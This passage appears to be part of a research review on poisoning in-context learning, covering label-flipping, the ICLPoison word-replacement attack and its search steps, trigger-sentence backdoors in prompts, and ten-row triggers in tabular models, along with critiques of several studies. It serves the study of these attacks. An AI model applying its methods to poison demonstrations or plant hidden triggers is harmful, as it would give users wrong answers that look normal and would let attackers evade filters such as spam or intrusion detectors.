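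Final normalisation may also matter. In this step, a standard transformer rescales its last hidden state to a limited size before computing its prediction. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove that this keeps the prediction within a fixed bound whatever the prompt contains, so the linear theorem's "any output" result cannot hold for such a model. The bound still gives little protection, because it has to include every ordinary answer and an attacker will often want one of those.

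Naim and colleagues also multiplied all the labels in a prompt by the same factor. Least squares multiplies its prediction by that factor, but the transformers' predictions grew by less, even in a model trained without final normalisation. If a model responds weakly to very large labels, an attacker will have more difficulty controlling its prediction through a single label.

However, the search's failure to find a one-label attack on a transformer is weak evidence that no such attack exists. Anwar and colleagues ran a similar search against ordinary least squares. Its prediction is linear in every label, so forging a single label can almost always produce the target exactly. Yet that search was much less successful with one label than with the features of one example.

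The researchers trained a separate eight-layer model for each context length and attacked it at that length. Longer contexts could make the models more robust when the number of poisoned examples was fixed, but robustness was about the same at every length when the proportion was fixed. The capped-label calculation gives the same pattern, because each row's influence falls as 1/M while the number of poisoned rows at a fixed proportion rises with M.

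Standard attention doesn't guarantee this dilution. It gives each position in the context a score for its match with the query and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. If the highest score exceeds every other by Δ, Naim and colleagues note, its position receives a weight of at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−Δ)),

where n is the number of positions. For a lead of 5, this minimum is 79% with 40 positions and 27% with 400. Raising the lead to 8 brings it back up to 88%. An attacker who could improve the match between a forged example and the query might therefore make up for a context ten times as long. Naim and colleagues didn't test poison, but they did observe such concentration when a query lay far outside the range of the training data. On average, attention in the first layer of one model was then about as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 1.8 positions. The result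 at fixed proportions suggests that dilution mostly held in the regression models that Anwar and colleagues attacked.

### Failed transfer as evidence about the algorithm

Many researchers have argued that a transformer trained on regression runs gradient descent or ordinary least squares in its layers. If so, it must give the same wrong answer as that algorithm on a poisoned prompt. The poor transfer reported in section 1 is therefore evidence against the claim.

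Two algorithms that look identical on clean data can give different predictions after one example is poisoned. Suppose there are 40 rows with a single feature, every feature and label is 1, and the query's feature is also 1. The one-step rule and least squares both predict 1. An attacker who wants a prediction of −1 then changes one row's feature to −15.8 and its label to 5. The one-step rule divides Σ xᵢyᵢ by the number of rows and predicts (39 − 79) / 40 = −1, as the attacker intended. Least squares divides the same sum by Σ xᵢ², which is now about 288.6, and predicts −0.14, far from the target.

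Anwar and colleagues found that poison from the one-step formula moved linear transformers' predictions almost exactly to the attacker's target. Poison from the same formula made GPT-2-style models' predictions worse but didn't move them to the target. An attacker who models the victim wrongly may therefore still be able to make its predictions worse without being able to control what they are.

The researchers compared the transformer's predictions with those of least squares on the same poisoned prompts. The gap between the predictions grew as the attack's target moved further from the true answer. With poisoned features, the gap was much larger when the poison was built against the transformer than when it was built against least squares. This suggests that the transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

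Clean prompts would not have revealed this. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which introduced the set-up that Anwar and colleagues reuse, describes least squares as the optimal estimator for this regression problem. So any model that learns the task well will make predictions close to those of least squares on clean prompts, whatever it computes internally.

The predictions of transformers and least squares also differ on unusual prompts that contain no poison. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer on straight-line problems with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested it on a range ten times as wide. Its mean squared error rose from 0.000009 to 27, while least squares remained exact. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites further experiments in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed once the distribution of prompts changed. It treats them as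 a counterexample to the idea that a model must have learned a general procedure if it performs well at regression.

This is evidence against the claim that these transformers run exactly least squares or one step of gradient descent on every input. A transformer might still approximate least squares on prompts like those in its training and behave differently on others. Anwar and colleagues also point out that transfer tests don't reveal the mechanism, so the differences could come from different parameterisations of the same algorithm. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) gives two reasons why proofs about simplified models may not carry over to standard transformers. Standard transformers have a different architecture, and training may fail to find an algorithm that the architecture could express.

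How poorly attacks transferred between transformers that differed only in their random seed (section 1) depended on the models' size. Feature attacks on three examples transferred well between models with three layers and between models with six, but progressively worse between larger ones. Poison built against a large model also worked poorly on models of any other size. This makes targeted attacks harder for an attacker who has only a substitute model. The attacker studied by He and colleagues has an easier task because any wrong answer is enough, and untargeted attacks generally transfer better.

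### Correct examples that mislead, and the effect of depth

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent gain in robustness from adding layers, though training on attacked prompts did help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, concluded that deeper models are more robust. Context hijacking means misleading a model with true statements. In one of their tests, GPT-2 models had to name the best sport of the tennis player Rafael Nadal after reading repeated statements that he is not good at basketball. The 12-layer model switched its answer to basketball after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after eleven. These models differ in total size as well as depth, so the comparison doesn't show that depth alone caused the gain.

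Their theory concerns a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1. The hidden weight vectors of different tasks cluster around a common direction, so the model can learn this direction in training and answer fairly well without any examples. The attacker fills the context with K copies of one example, which lies on the boundary between the classes at the point nearest the query and has the opposite label to the query's. Li, Zhang and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of an example just across the boundary, for which that label would be correct.

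They prove that a linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent on the context. With the best settings, it starts from the common direction, and the size of each step shrinks in proportion to 1/(N × L), where N is the number of examples in a training prompt. For enough copies, the chance of a wrong answer is then at most

a − b × (1 − q/L)^L,

where a and b are constants and q grows in proportion to K × d / N, apart from logarithmic factors. More hijacking copies raise this limit, while more layers or longer training prompts lower it. The authors' explanation is that a deeper model takes many small steps, which the hijacking examples disturb less than a few large ones.

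In this formula, adding layers soon stops helping much. If q = 0.5, the term (1 − q/L)^L is 0.50 for one layer and 0.59 for four, and it never exceeds 0.61. Doubling the length of the training prompts halves q and raises the term to 0.75 with only one layer. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a shallow model could do better than its limit. In experiments with trained linear transformers, though, the deeper models kept higher accuracy under attack. All of them fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, as the number of copies increased.

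Differences between the two papers' attacks could explain the disagreement. Li, Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of hijacking example for every model, and it has to overcome a tendency the model learned in training. The attacker in the regression experiments searches for new poison against each model's weights, so a deeper model faces poison designed for it. The regression tasks also have hidden weights that average to zero, so the model has no typical answer to fall back on. Depth may therefore help against a fixed set of misleading examples but not against an attacker who adapts to the model. The papers agree on context length, because q depends on the ratio of hijacking examples to training length.

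### Prior odds and evidence

The tendency that hijacking has to overcome resembles the prior in the Bayesian account of in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes the model's belief in a concept as

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence ratio,

where the evidence ratio compares how probable the context is with and without the concept. If the demonstrations are independent, each multiplies the odds by its own ratio.

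The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a model that classifies film reviews starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its task is to report the sentiment rather than reverse it, and assigns a 10% chance that any given label is wrong. A review with a reversed label is then nine times as probable under the reversed task as under the normal one, so each forged demonstration multiplies the odds of the reversed task by nine. The first raises the probability of the reversed task from 1% to about 8%, the second to 45% and the third to 88%. Three are therefore enough to make the reversed task more probable, and the third adds far more to its probability than the first.

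Each clean demonstration shifts the odds by 9 to 1 in the opposite direction, so it cancels one forged demonstration. The attacker always needs three more forged demonstrations than clean ones, which means eight if the context contains five clean ones and fifty-three if it contains fifty. The share of demonstrations that must be forged therefore falls towards a half as the context grows. In the regression example with capped labels, a tenth of the rows was enough at either length.

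The effect of a forged demonstration also depends on how much weight the model gives to labels. If the model assigned each label a 1% chance of being wrong, each demonstration would multiply the odds by 99. One forged demonstration would bring the odds to even, and a second would bring them to 99 to 1 in the attacker's favor. A model that gives its examples more weight learns a genuine task faster but is also easier to mislead.

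Real models probably don't add up evidence this neatly. *AutoElicit* reports violations of Bayesian consistency (section 1), and later examples also seem to count for less than earlier ones. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how language models infer the structure of a graph from their context, places the tipping point at (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) examples, where b is the log prior odds for the hypothesis, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the degree of diminishing returns. With the film-review numbers and an illustrative α of 0.5, the tipping point is about 4.4, so the attacker would need five forged demonstrations instead of three.

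An attacker who poisons training can alter more of this calculation. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) treats the prior over tasks and the probability of each example under each task as set before the model reads any demonstrations. Poisoned context supplies false evidence but leaves both unchanged. Poisoned training data could raise the prior odds of the reversed task from 1:99 to 1:1, and a single forged demonstration would then raise that task's probability to 90%. It could also teach the model to give certain examples more weight.

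A single training row also has unbounded influence in ordinary least squares, so this contrast isn't about the size of one example's effect. In the earlier table of 40 rows with features and labels of 1, an attacker who changes one label to −79 moves the prediction to (39 − 79) / 40 = −1. With 400 rows, the label must be −799 to produce the same prediction, so one row's influence weakens as rows are added, just as it does in the linear transformer. As with the one-step rule (section 2), the harm is the same through training as through a prompt. Ordinary least squares and the linear transformer are both vulnerable because they add up labels without limiting the effect of an extreme one. In the film-review example, the model limits that effect by assigning some probability to wrong labels.

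In Bayesian terms, a row used to fit a least-squares line is evidence about that line, just like a row in a context. Changing the prior differs from changing the evidence only when a model first learns from many tasks and then reads a new one. In the linear transformer, poison in the first stage would change the matrix W, which determines how much each later row affects the prediction. Anwar and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps on batches of 1,024 prompts, or about two billion prompts, so a single poisoned prompt with labels of ordinary size would probably change W very little, whereas a single forged row in a context of 40 can determine the prediction. How much poison it takes to change the weights of a large language model has to be measured separately.

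## Wrong labels and altered wording in language-model prompts

"Poisoned demonstration" covers both dirty-label attacks, which give an example a wrong label, and clean-label attacks, which alter its wording (section 1). An attacker can write a false label without access to a model, but altering the wording requires an open model to search with and several minutes of computation per example. Language models respond very differently to false labels and altered wording, so we can infer little about one from a finding about the other.

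### Random, flipped and uniform labels

Two early findings about wrong labels seem to conflict. In 2022, Min and colleagues gave demonstrations random labels and found that accuracy barely fell. In 2023, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels consistently, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa. According to Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt the flipped labels, but smaller ones could not.

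Both findings can hold because random labels and flipped labels provide different evidence. On a two-class task, a random label is right half the time, so a set of them doesn't consistently favour either the normal task or the reversed one, and the model can fall back on what it learned in pretraining. The demonstrations still show it the format, the kind of text and the possible answers. Flipped labels all favour the reversed task, and larger models seem more likely to follow that evidence even though pretraining makes the reversed task improbable.

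Random labels can still do some harm by chance. In a prompt with five random binary labels, at least four are wrong in 6 cases out of 32, and the prompt is then close to one with every label flipped.

Wrong labels also do more harm when a task has more classes. As a baseline for their own attack, He and colleagues drew each label uniformly at random from all the labels of the task, so about half stay correct by luck with two classes but only about a quarter with four. Llama 2 7B lost 6.5 points of accuracy on film reviews, 11.5 on lines of poetry with three sentiment labels, and 29.5 on tweets with four emotion labels. The paper's statement that random labels reduce accuracy by less than 7% fits the film reviews but not the other tasks. Other factors also matter, because Falcon-7B, another open model, lost 0.7 points on film reviews but 20.4 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and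 both tasks have two classes.

Krishna Kumar tested flipped labels on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt began with an instruction describing the task, followed by up to eight demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. The second score is roughly halfway between the 7.5% or so expected if the model had fully adopted the flipped labels and the 90% or so expected if it had ignored them, which was its accuracy without demonstrations. The average doesn't show whether the model followed the flipped labels in some prompts and not in others, or was uncertain on each query.

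Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Flipping always changes the label, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero even for a model that reversed every answer. The accuracies support a weaker conclusion, that eight flipped demonstrations make the classifier much less accurate but do not make it reliably give the flipped labels.

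When a task has more than two classes, an attacker can lower accuracy without controlling the answers. On a news-topic task, flipped labels cut the same model's accuracy from 85.6% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of its answers matched the label the demonstrations implied. The remaining 35.3% were other wrong labels.

On one task, demonstrations with flipped labels worked better than no demonstrations. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, it scored 40.6% without demonstrations, 71.6% with flipped labels and 78.4% with correct ones. Krishna Kumar suggests that even corrupted demonstrations give a model useful information about a task it handles badly. A developer who compared the poisoned prompt only with one without demonstrations would conclude that the demonstrations were working and miss that the flipped labels had lowered accuracy by about seven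 points.

An attacker can also give every demonstration the same label. Liu (2026) tested this in *In-Context Fixation* on six open base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained further to follow instructions. The main task was to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. With balanced labels, the models preferred "dog" for 51 to 86% of the dog descriptions. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", no model did so for more than 12%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the best evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to zero. With one "dog" label among the eight, it still got 42% right.

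In a simple targeted attack, the attacker fills the prompt with examples labelled "negative" to make a classifier answer "negative". The classifier then gets only positive queries wrong, so its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of both classes falls to about 50%. This can also happen without an attacker. If a program draws five examples at random from a balanced pool, all five have the same label in one prompt out of sixteen. Models trained to follow instructions also failed when Liu gave them plain text, but the usual chat format narrowed the gap between the two kinds of prompt to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

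Liu then replaced the labels with nonsense words drawn from a list of five. Four models assigned between 42 and 67% of the next-word probability to those five words, and less than 0.2% to the correct animal. Someone who controls the labels can therefore make a classifier produce answers that the surrounding program cannot use. Liu argues that this result is inconsistent with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, because varied nonsense should give a Bayesian learner no information about the task. That seems too strong, because such a prompt is good evidence for a task in which the answer is always one of those five words.

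The models could still recognise the dog when they answered "cat". Liu translated the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B into answers layer by layer and found the correct answer in almost every case at layers 9 to 11 of 16, but it was gone by layer 14. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention activations at three layers from a run with correctly labelled demonstrations into a run with uniform labels. This raised the average probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the correctly labelled run. In this case, the false labels changed the answer through a few late layers.

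The models in these two studies are fairly recent but small. If larger models follow flipped labels more readily, as Wei and colleagues found, the halfway result for Llama-3.1-8B may understate the danger for a large model. However, Wei and colleagues, like Min and colleagues, tested models that newer ones have long since replaced. Longer prompts might also matter. According to Krishna Kumar, a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues shows that small models struggle to adopt flipped labels even after hundreds of examples, while Liu cites the same study as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases. Both descriptions could be accurate if the outcome depends on model size.

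### How ICLPoison alters the wording

ICLPoison, an attack by He et al., alters the wording of a prompt. In-context learning has no training loss to target, so the attacker searches for edits that disturb the model's hidden states in every layer (section 2).

Words don't change by small steps the way numbers do, so the attacker cannot simply follow a gradient. ICLPoison uses a greedy search, which makes the best available change at each step without revisiting earlier ones. To replace words, the attacker

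1. deletes each word of the example in turn, measures how far the hidden states move, and selects the five words with the largest effect;
2. lists possible replacements for each selected word, using GloVe, a method that represents words as vectors, to find those with the most similar vectors;
3. tries each replacement in the text and keeps the one that moves the hidden states furthest, then goes on to the next word.

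A second version does the same with single characters, including punctuation and spaces. A third leaves the text unchanged and appends up to five tokens, choosing each from the model's whole vocabulary.

Making five edits to one film review took an average of 343 seconds for word replacements, 197 for character edits and 571 for appended tokens. This is slower than flipping a label, but the attacker can make the edits before anyone submits a query.

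He and colleagues tested the attack on five classification datasets and eight models: Llama 2 7B, two sizes of Pythia, Falcon-7B, GPT-J-6B, MPT-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt normally contained five randomly chosen demonstrations, each with at most five edits. In the main experiment, the researchers poisoned every example in the pool, as if a developer had downloaded the attacker's whole dataset. They created the poison for each open model using that model's own hidden states. The hidden states of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are not public, so for those models they used the poison made for Llama 2.

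The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the models, from the latest version of the paper.

| Task | Classes | Llama 2 7B, clean | Llama 2 7B, random labels | Llama 2 7B, word replacements | GPT-4, clean | GPT-4, random labels | GPT-4, word replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 2 | 63.8 | 55.5 | 15.3 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 73.1 |
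| Sentiment of poetry | 3 | 62.9 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 72.4 | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| Emotion of tweets | 4 | 73.1 | 43.6 | 11.9 | 84.9 | 81.7 | 80.9 |
| News topics | 4 | 73.2 | 57.0 | 13.6 | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.2 |

Llama 2 did far worse with altered wording than with random labels on every task. GPT-4 lost about 11 points on average from word replacements, 9 from changed characters and 11 from appended tokens. On the tweets, GPT-4's loss from word replacements was less than a point larger than its loss from random labels.

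Imperfect transfer between models doesn't fully explain why GPT-4 lost less accuracy than the open models. The word replacements were optimised against Llama 2, so the other open models also received poison made for a different model. On film reviews, all five of them lost at least 38 points, while GPT-4 lost 13.6. MPT-7B's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 29.8%, and Pythia-2.8B's from 76.5% to 38.5%. He et al. suggest that larger models resist better. This fits the gap between GPT-4 and the open models, but Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model, lost the fewest points of the five. GPT-4 also differs from the open models in its training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

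The attack did not depend on the exact form of the prompt. Under word replacement, Llama 2's accuracy on film reviews was between 17.9% and 18.5% across three templates, and between 14.3% and 19.3% with three, five or seven demonstrations.

In the experiments, small edits could wreck in-context learning in open models from 2021 to 2023 and noticeably weaken GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested, and a model released in 2026 might respond differently.

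He and colleagues also cite a related attack by Yao Qiang, who optimised suffixes on the demonstrations to mislead what the model generates.

### When only part of the pool is poisoned

An attacker will more often control a small share of the demonstration pool than all of it. He and colleagues retested Llama 2 on a mix of poisoned and clean film reviews. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 75.6% when 10% of the pool had replaced words, and to 67.1% when 20% did. At these rates, appending tokens did slightly more damage than replacing words, and changing characters did slightly less. In the first version of the paper, He and colleagues reported smaller losses of over 7 points at 10% and 15 points at 20%.

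These averages combine prompts that contain poison with prompts that do not. If 10% of the pool is poisoned and a program draws five examples at random, 59% of prompts contain no poisoned example. If those prompts keep the clean accuracy, the other 41% must have lost about 32 points on average to produce the overall loss of 13. Four out of five of these poisoned prompts contain only one poisoned example. When the whole pool was poisoned, and therefore all five examples, the loss was 70 points. The first poisoned example in a prompt therefore appears to cause considerably more than a fifth of the loss that five cause.

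Randomly labeling 10% of the pool reduced performance by only half a point. About half of those labels were still correct, so the budgets are not quite equal, but that is much too small a mismatch to explain the difference in effect.

### Why accuracy falls below 50%

When every demonstration was poisoned, Llama 2's accuracy on film reviews was 70.1% with one word replaced in each demonstration, 52.9% with two, 39.1% with three, 26.4% with four and 18.5% with five. Something more than lost information must be involved, because if distorting the hidden states only destroyed the model's knowledge of the task, the model would have to guess between "positive" and "negative", and its accuracy would settle near 50%.

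A simple bias towards one label is unlikely to explain the low accuracy under attack. A model that always gave the same label, as in Liu's experiments, would again score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of both classes. He and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for one label. It raised clean accuracy to 90.4%, but accuracy under attack was still only 19.2%.

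The model might instead have reversed its answers. This is possible for film reviews, where 18.5% correct means that the opposite answers would be 81.5% correct, a little below the clean accuracy. It is very implausible for grammatical judgements, where Pythia-6.9B scored 55.2% on clean prompts and 10.4% after word replacement. If all its answers were valid labels, reversing them would give 89.6% accuracy, which is higher than GPT-4's on clean prompts. Damaging the prompt is very unlikely to have made a model that could hardly do the task so good at telling the two classes apart. Always giving one label would not explain the 10.4% either, unless only about one test sentence in ten had that label, and CoLA's labels are much more balanced than that.

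A third possibility is that the attacked model often answered with a word that was not a label, which the researchers' program would presumably count as wrong. Accuracy could then fall to any level, whatever the number of classes. This fits the table, where the attacked Llama 2 scored between 11.9% and 18.5% on tasks with two, three and four classes. Guessing among the labels would have scored between 25% and 50%.

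The calibration result is evidence against this explanation, at least for film reviews. Contextual calibration usually compares only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so the answer is always one of them. If He and colleagues used it that way, 19.2% accuracy means that the wrong label had the higher calibrated probability on about four out of five reviews.

Such a reversal could have happened because the replaced words changed what the reviews meant. GloVe gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, as opposites such as "good" and "bad" often do. Sentences in the film-review dataset average about 15 tokens, so five replacements can change a third of a sentence. Some of the replacements printed in the paper are not synonyms, such as "coarse" for "crude" in a report on oil prices. If a review's meaning changed, it would no longer match its label, and the attack would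 partly amount to flipping labels. This would also help explain why paraphrasing the poisoned examples undid far more of the damage from appended tokens than from replaced words.

But changed meaning cannot be the whole explanation, because appended tokens brought accuracy down to 20.4% while leaving the original review intact. Openly flipped labels did less harm in Krishna Kumar's experiments, where eight of them left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 47.4% accuracy. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Krishna Kumar used a newer model, included a written instruction in the prompt, and excluded answers outside the label set from the calculation. Still, it would be surprising if correct labels with a few odd tokens reversed a model's answers more thoroughly than false labels did.

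He and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers were the opposite label and how many were something else, so the 18.5% remains unexplained. If the model mostly produced unusable text, a developer could recover part of the accuracy by allowing only valid labels. If it mostly chose the opposite label, that restriction would not help, and users would receive wrong answers that look normal.

### The study of health posts

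In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) wanted to test poisoned demonstrations on a realistic task. They collected Twitter posts about human metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus, and classified them as positive, negative or neutral with five demonstrations per prompt. Their attack was much simpler than ICLPoison. For each demonstration, it randomly replaced some words with synonyms, changed "is" to "is not", or did nothing. They report that the attack changed 67% of the predicted labels and conclude that in-context learning is highly vulnerable.

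The accuracy figures do not support this conclusion. Accuracy rose slightly under attack, from 33.4% with clean demonstrations to 36.9% with poisoned ones, and random guessing among three labels gives 33.3%. Two independent sets of random guesses also disagree on two thirds of the posts, almost exactly the reported rate of changed labels. A classifier that guesses has no accuracy above chance to lose, and its labels will change from one run to the next even if nobody alters the examples.

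Judging by the other figures, nearly all the test posts were probably neutral. Averaged over the three classes, precision on clean demonstrations was 0.33, recall was 0.44, and the F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.17. A classifier would get these values if almost every post were neutral and it found a third of the neutral ones. If so, a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right almost every time.

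Jhuma and Faisal also write that a placeholder function simulated the predictions "for demonstration purposes", and that calls to the actual model, Zephyr-7B-β, could replace it later. The results are therefore not evidence of how Zephyr or any other language model responds to poisoned demonstrations. To measure that response, researchers would need a classifier that does clearly better than guessing on clean prompts. They would also need to compare two clean runs with different demonstrations to see how much the labels vary without poison, because they could attribute only changes beyond that variation to the poison.

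## Hidden triggers in prompts and in weights

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears in the query. Let t(x) be the query x with the trigger added, and y* the answer the attacker wants. The model has a backdoor if

f(C, t(x); θ) = y* for nearly every x,

while f(C, x; θ) stays about as accurate as it was before the attack. The attacker can create this behaviour by poisoning either θ or C, since the definition depends only on what the model does.

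Whether a backdoor is in the prompt or in the weights, the rarity of its trigger hides it from ordinary tests. If a phrase occurs in one message out of a million, a test of a classifier on 1,000 ordinary messages has about a 0.1% chance of including it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes an attacker who exploits this with a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. Before releasing the model, the attacker measures its performance on harmless tasks, so that people will want to use it.

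The two kinds of backdoor differ in what an inspector can find. Someone who opens a file of weights sees billions of numbers, none of which stands for "answer 'negative' when this phrase appears". The training data might show the association, but people who download a model often don't get its data. In a prompt, the examples that teach the association are in plain text, so it makes sense to call this a visible backdoor. Anyone who reads the context could notice that the same odd sentence keeps appearing beside the same label. But the user of a service rarely sees the demonstrations in its prompt, and the company that runs it may never have read them closely.

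### Correct labels that teach a trigger

ICLAttack, introduced by Zhao and colleagues and described in section 2, makes a visible backdoor harder to notice by keeping every label correct. They tested it on film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics, with about ten to twelve demonstrations per prompt, four to six of which carried the trigger. For film reviews, the attacker adds the same harmless sentence to the end of several negative reviews, then adds it to a positive review and submits that as the query. The attack succeeds if the model answers "negative".

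When the trigger and the review's real sentiment disagreed, the models followed the trigger almost every time. This is surprising because the two point to the same label in every poisoned demonstration, so the examples never show the model which to follow. A model that relied on what it learned in pretraining would follow the sentiment.

The table gives results, in percent, on film reviews for some of the 15 models tested on this task. In the template version, the attacker changes the wording around the reviews instead of adding a sentence to them.

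| Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, trigger sentence | Attack success, trigger sentence | Clean accuracy, altered template | Attack success, altered template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 88.85 | 88.03 | 98.68 | 87.48 | 94.61 |
| OPT-6.7B | 91.16 | 91.27 | 99.78 | 91.32 | 99.89 |
| GPT-J-6B | 90.94 | 90.28 | 98.35 | 87.58 | 89.58 |
| OPT-30B | 94.45 | 94.07 | 85.15 | 92.92 | 89.77 |
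| OPT-66B | 92.86 | 93.36 | 98.24 | 94.34 | 81.85 |
| Falcon-180B | 92.97 | 94.51 | 86.58 | 95.06 | 80.76 |

Across all 15 models, the trigger sentence succeeded on 85 to 100% of the reviews. Only GPT-Neo-1.3B lost more than a point of accuracy on clean reviews, falling by 5.4 points. On news topics, the success rate was 89 to 99%. When the researchers put the trigger into queries but left the demonstrations clean, three OPT models gave the attacker's answer only 1 to 3% of the time. So the poisoned demonstrations caused nearly all of the success on film reviews.

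The results on offensive tweets, where the attacker wants the answer "not offensive", are less convincing. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on several models. However, the paper's percentages all fit a test set of 858 tweets, 239 of them offensive, so answering "not offensive" every time would be 72.14% accurate, which is exactly OPT-1.3B's accuracy without an attack. If OPT-1.3B was giving that answer to every tweet, its attack success rate would be 100% without any backdoor. OPT-30B was 76.69% accurate before the attack, so it must have recognised at least 39 of the offensive tweets, and at least that part of its 100% is due to the attack. Zhao and colleagues report the control with clean demonstrations only for film reviews.

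The attack's success also depends on where the trigger sentence is. On OPT-6.7B, the success rate was 99.8% with the sentence at the end of both the demonstrations and the query, 36.2% with it at the start, and 19.8% with it in random positions. A sentence at the end comes just before the label, so the model may be copying a pattern from the few words before each answer without learning a general rule about the sentence. This dependence on position makes the attack harder to carry out, since an attacker who can get a phrase into someone's query can't always choose where it goes.

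If the service used the altered template for every query, the classifier would label almost everything "negative" and fail the simplest test. The altered template therefore works as a backdoor only if someone can switch templates for chosen queries.

In another test, GPT-4 summarized Chinese texts, and the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. But in this test the researchers also changed the example answers and used biased instructions, so the result doesn't show that correct examples alone can mislead GPT-4. The other models date from 2021 to 2023, and newer ones may respond differently.

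### Why an attacker would bother

An attacker who controls the whole deployment doesn't need ICLAttack (section 2), because one line of code could return "negative" whenever the phrase appears. The attack makes more sense for someone who controls only the demonstrations.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a third-party spam filter whose users can only submit messages. Suppose a company runs the filter itself but buys the demonstrations from a contractor. The company tests the filter on its own mail, finds that it works well, and deploys it. Months later, the contractor can send spam that ends with the trigger sentence, and the filter lets it through.

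This scenario works because the attacker writes the query. Anyone can send an email, so the contractor needs no access to the company's systems after delivering the examples. If the classifier sorted the company's internal reports instead, the contractor would need another way to get the trigger into them.

However, someone at the company could ask why four of the supplied emails end with the same irrelevant sentence. Any backdoor with a rare trigger, including the line of code, also passes ordinary tests. The demonstrations have the added advantage for the attacker of containing nothing that looks like an instruction or a false label, but this matters only if someone would have inspected the code or the labels.

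### Ten rows in a table of 2,000

When the context is a table, the attacker may need to control only a tiny share of it. Nassiri and colleagues tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on classifying records of network traffic as benign or malicious. The records came from one dataset of general traffic (CIC-IDS2017) and one of attacks by hijacked household devices (N-BaIoT). The models received 2,000 labelled rows as context, half from each class, and classified 1,000 others. The researchers repeated each test five times.

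To plant the backdoor, they changed selected features of some context rows to a value ten standard deviations above the mean and labelled those rows "benign". They then made the same change to malicious queries and counted how many the model classified as benign. Unlike ICLAttack, this method gives the triggered examples the wrong label, so the context shows directly that the trigger overrides the other features.

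With ten poisoned rows, or 0.5% of the context, attack success on the general traffic averaged 95.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% for TabICL. On the household devices, it was 100% and 99.7%. On the general traffic, both models classified every triggered query as benign with 40 poisoned rows, and even with 400 they classified more than 99.8% of clean queries correctly. The position of the trigger mattered much less than in ICLAttack. Success was at least 91.7% whether the altered features came first, in the middle, last or at random among the columns.

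Wrong labels without a trigger did far less damage. The researchers relabelled malicious rows as benign and left their features unchanged. At a budget of 10%, both models kept more than 99% accuracy on the general traffic. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 kept 98.9%, but TabICL fell to 88.2%, with large differences between runs. That drop could still be serious. If half the test rows were malicious and all the errors were missed attacks, TabICL would have missed almost a quarter of the attacks, though the attacker could not have chosen which ones.

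The attacker who could only choose genuine, correctly labelled rows achieved no systematic effect (section 2). Nassiri and colleagues measured that attack and label flipping by the general loss of accuracy, but the backdoor by its success on triggered queries, so the three results can't be ranked on a single scale. They do show that neither label flipping nor row selection let the attacker change predictions on demand, as the trigger did. Nassiri and colleagues caution that they tried only one way of selecting rows.

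Distance may explain why so few triggered rows are enough. The squared difference between two random rows of general traffic averages 2 per standardised feature, or 150 over the 75 features. If only one of the rows has the trigger, each triggered feature adds about 100. A trigger in two features would therefore put a query much further from every typical clean row than those rows are from each other, without adding to its distance from the ten triggered rows. A model that relies on similar rows would mostly use those ten, which are all labelled "benign". A row with only its label flipped stays among hundreds of similar, correctly labelled rows, which can outweigh it. Nassiri and colleagues did not test this explanation.

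The same extreme values make the backdoor easy to see. A person who sorted each column would find the triggered rows at one end, unless genuine traffic also reaches such values. The paper describes subtler triggers, which add between 0.25 and 8 standard deviations to a feature, but gives no success rates for them, so the results don't show how far an attacker can weaken the trigger before it stops working. The paper also doesn't report testing the trigger on a clean context (section 2) for the two tabular foundation models.

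The experiment included XGBoost, a conventional method that fits a set of decision trees. In the trigger and label tests, the researchers trained it on the clean version of each table, so its training data contained no poison. The attack's success rate of zero on XGBoost therefore shows only that the altered query values didn't fool a model without a backdoor, not that fitted models resist triggers better.

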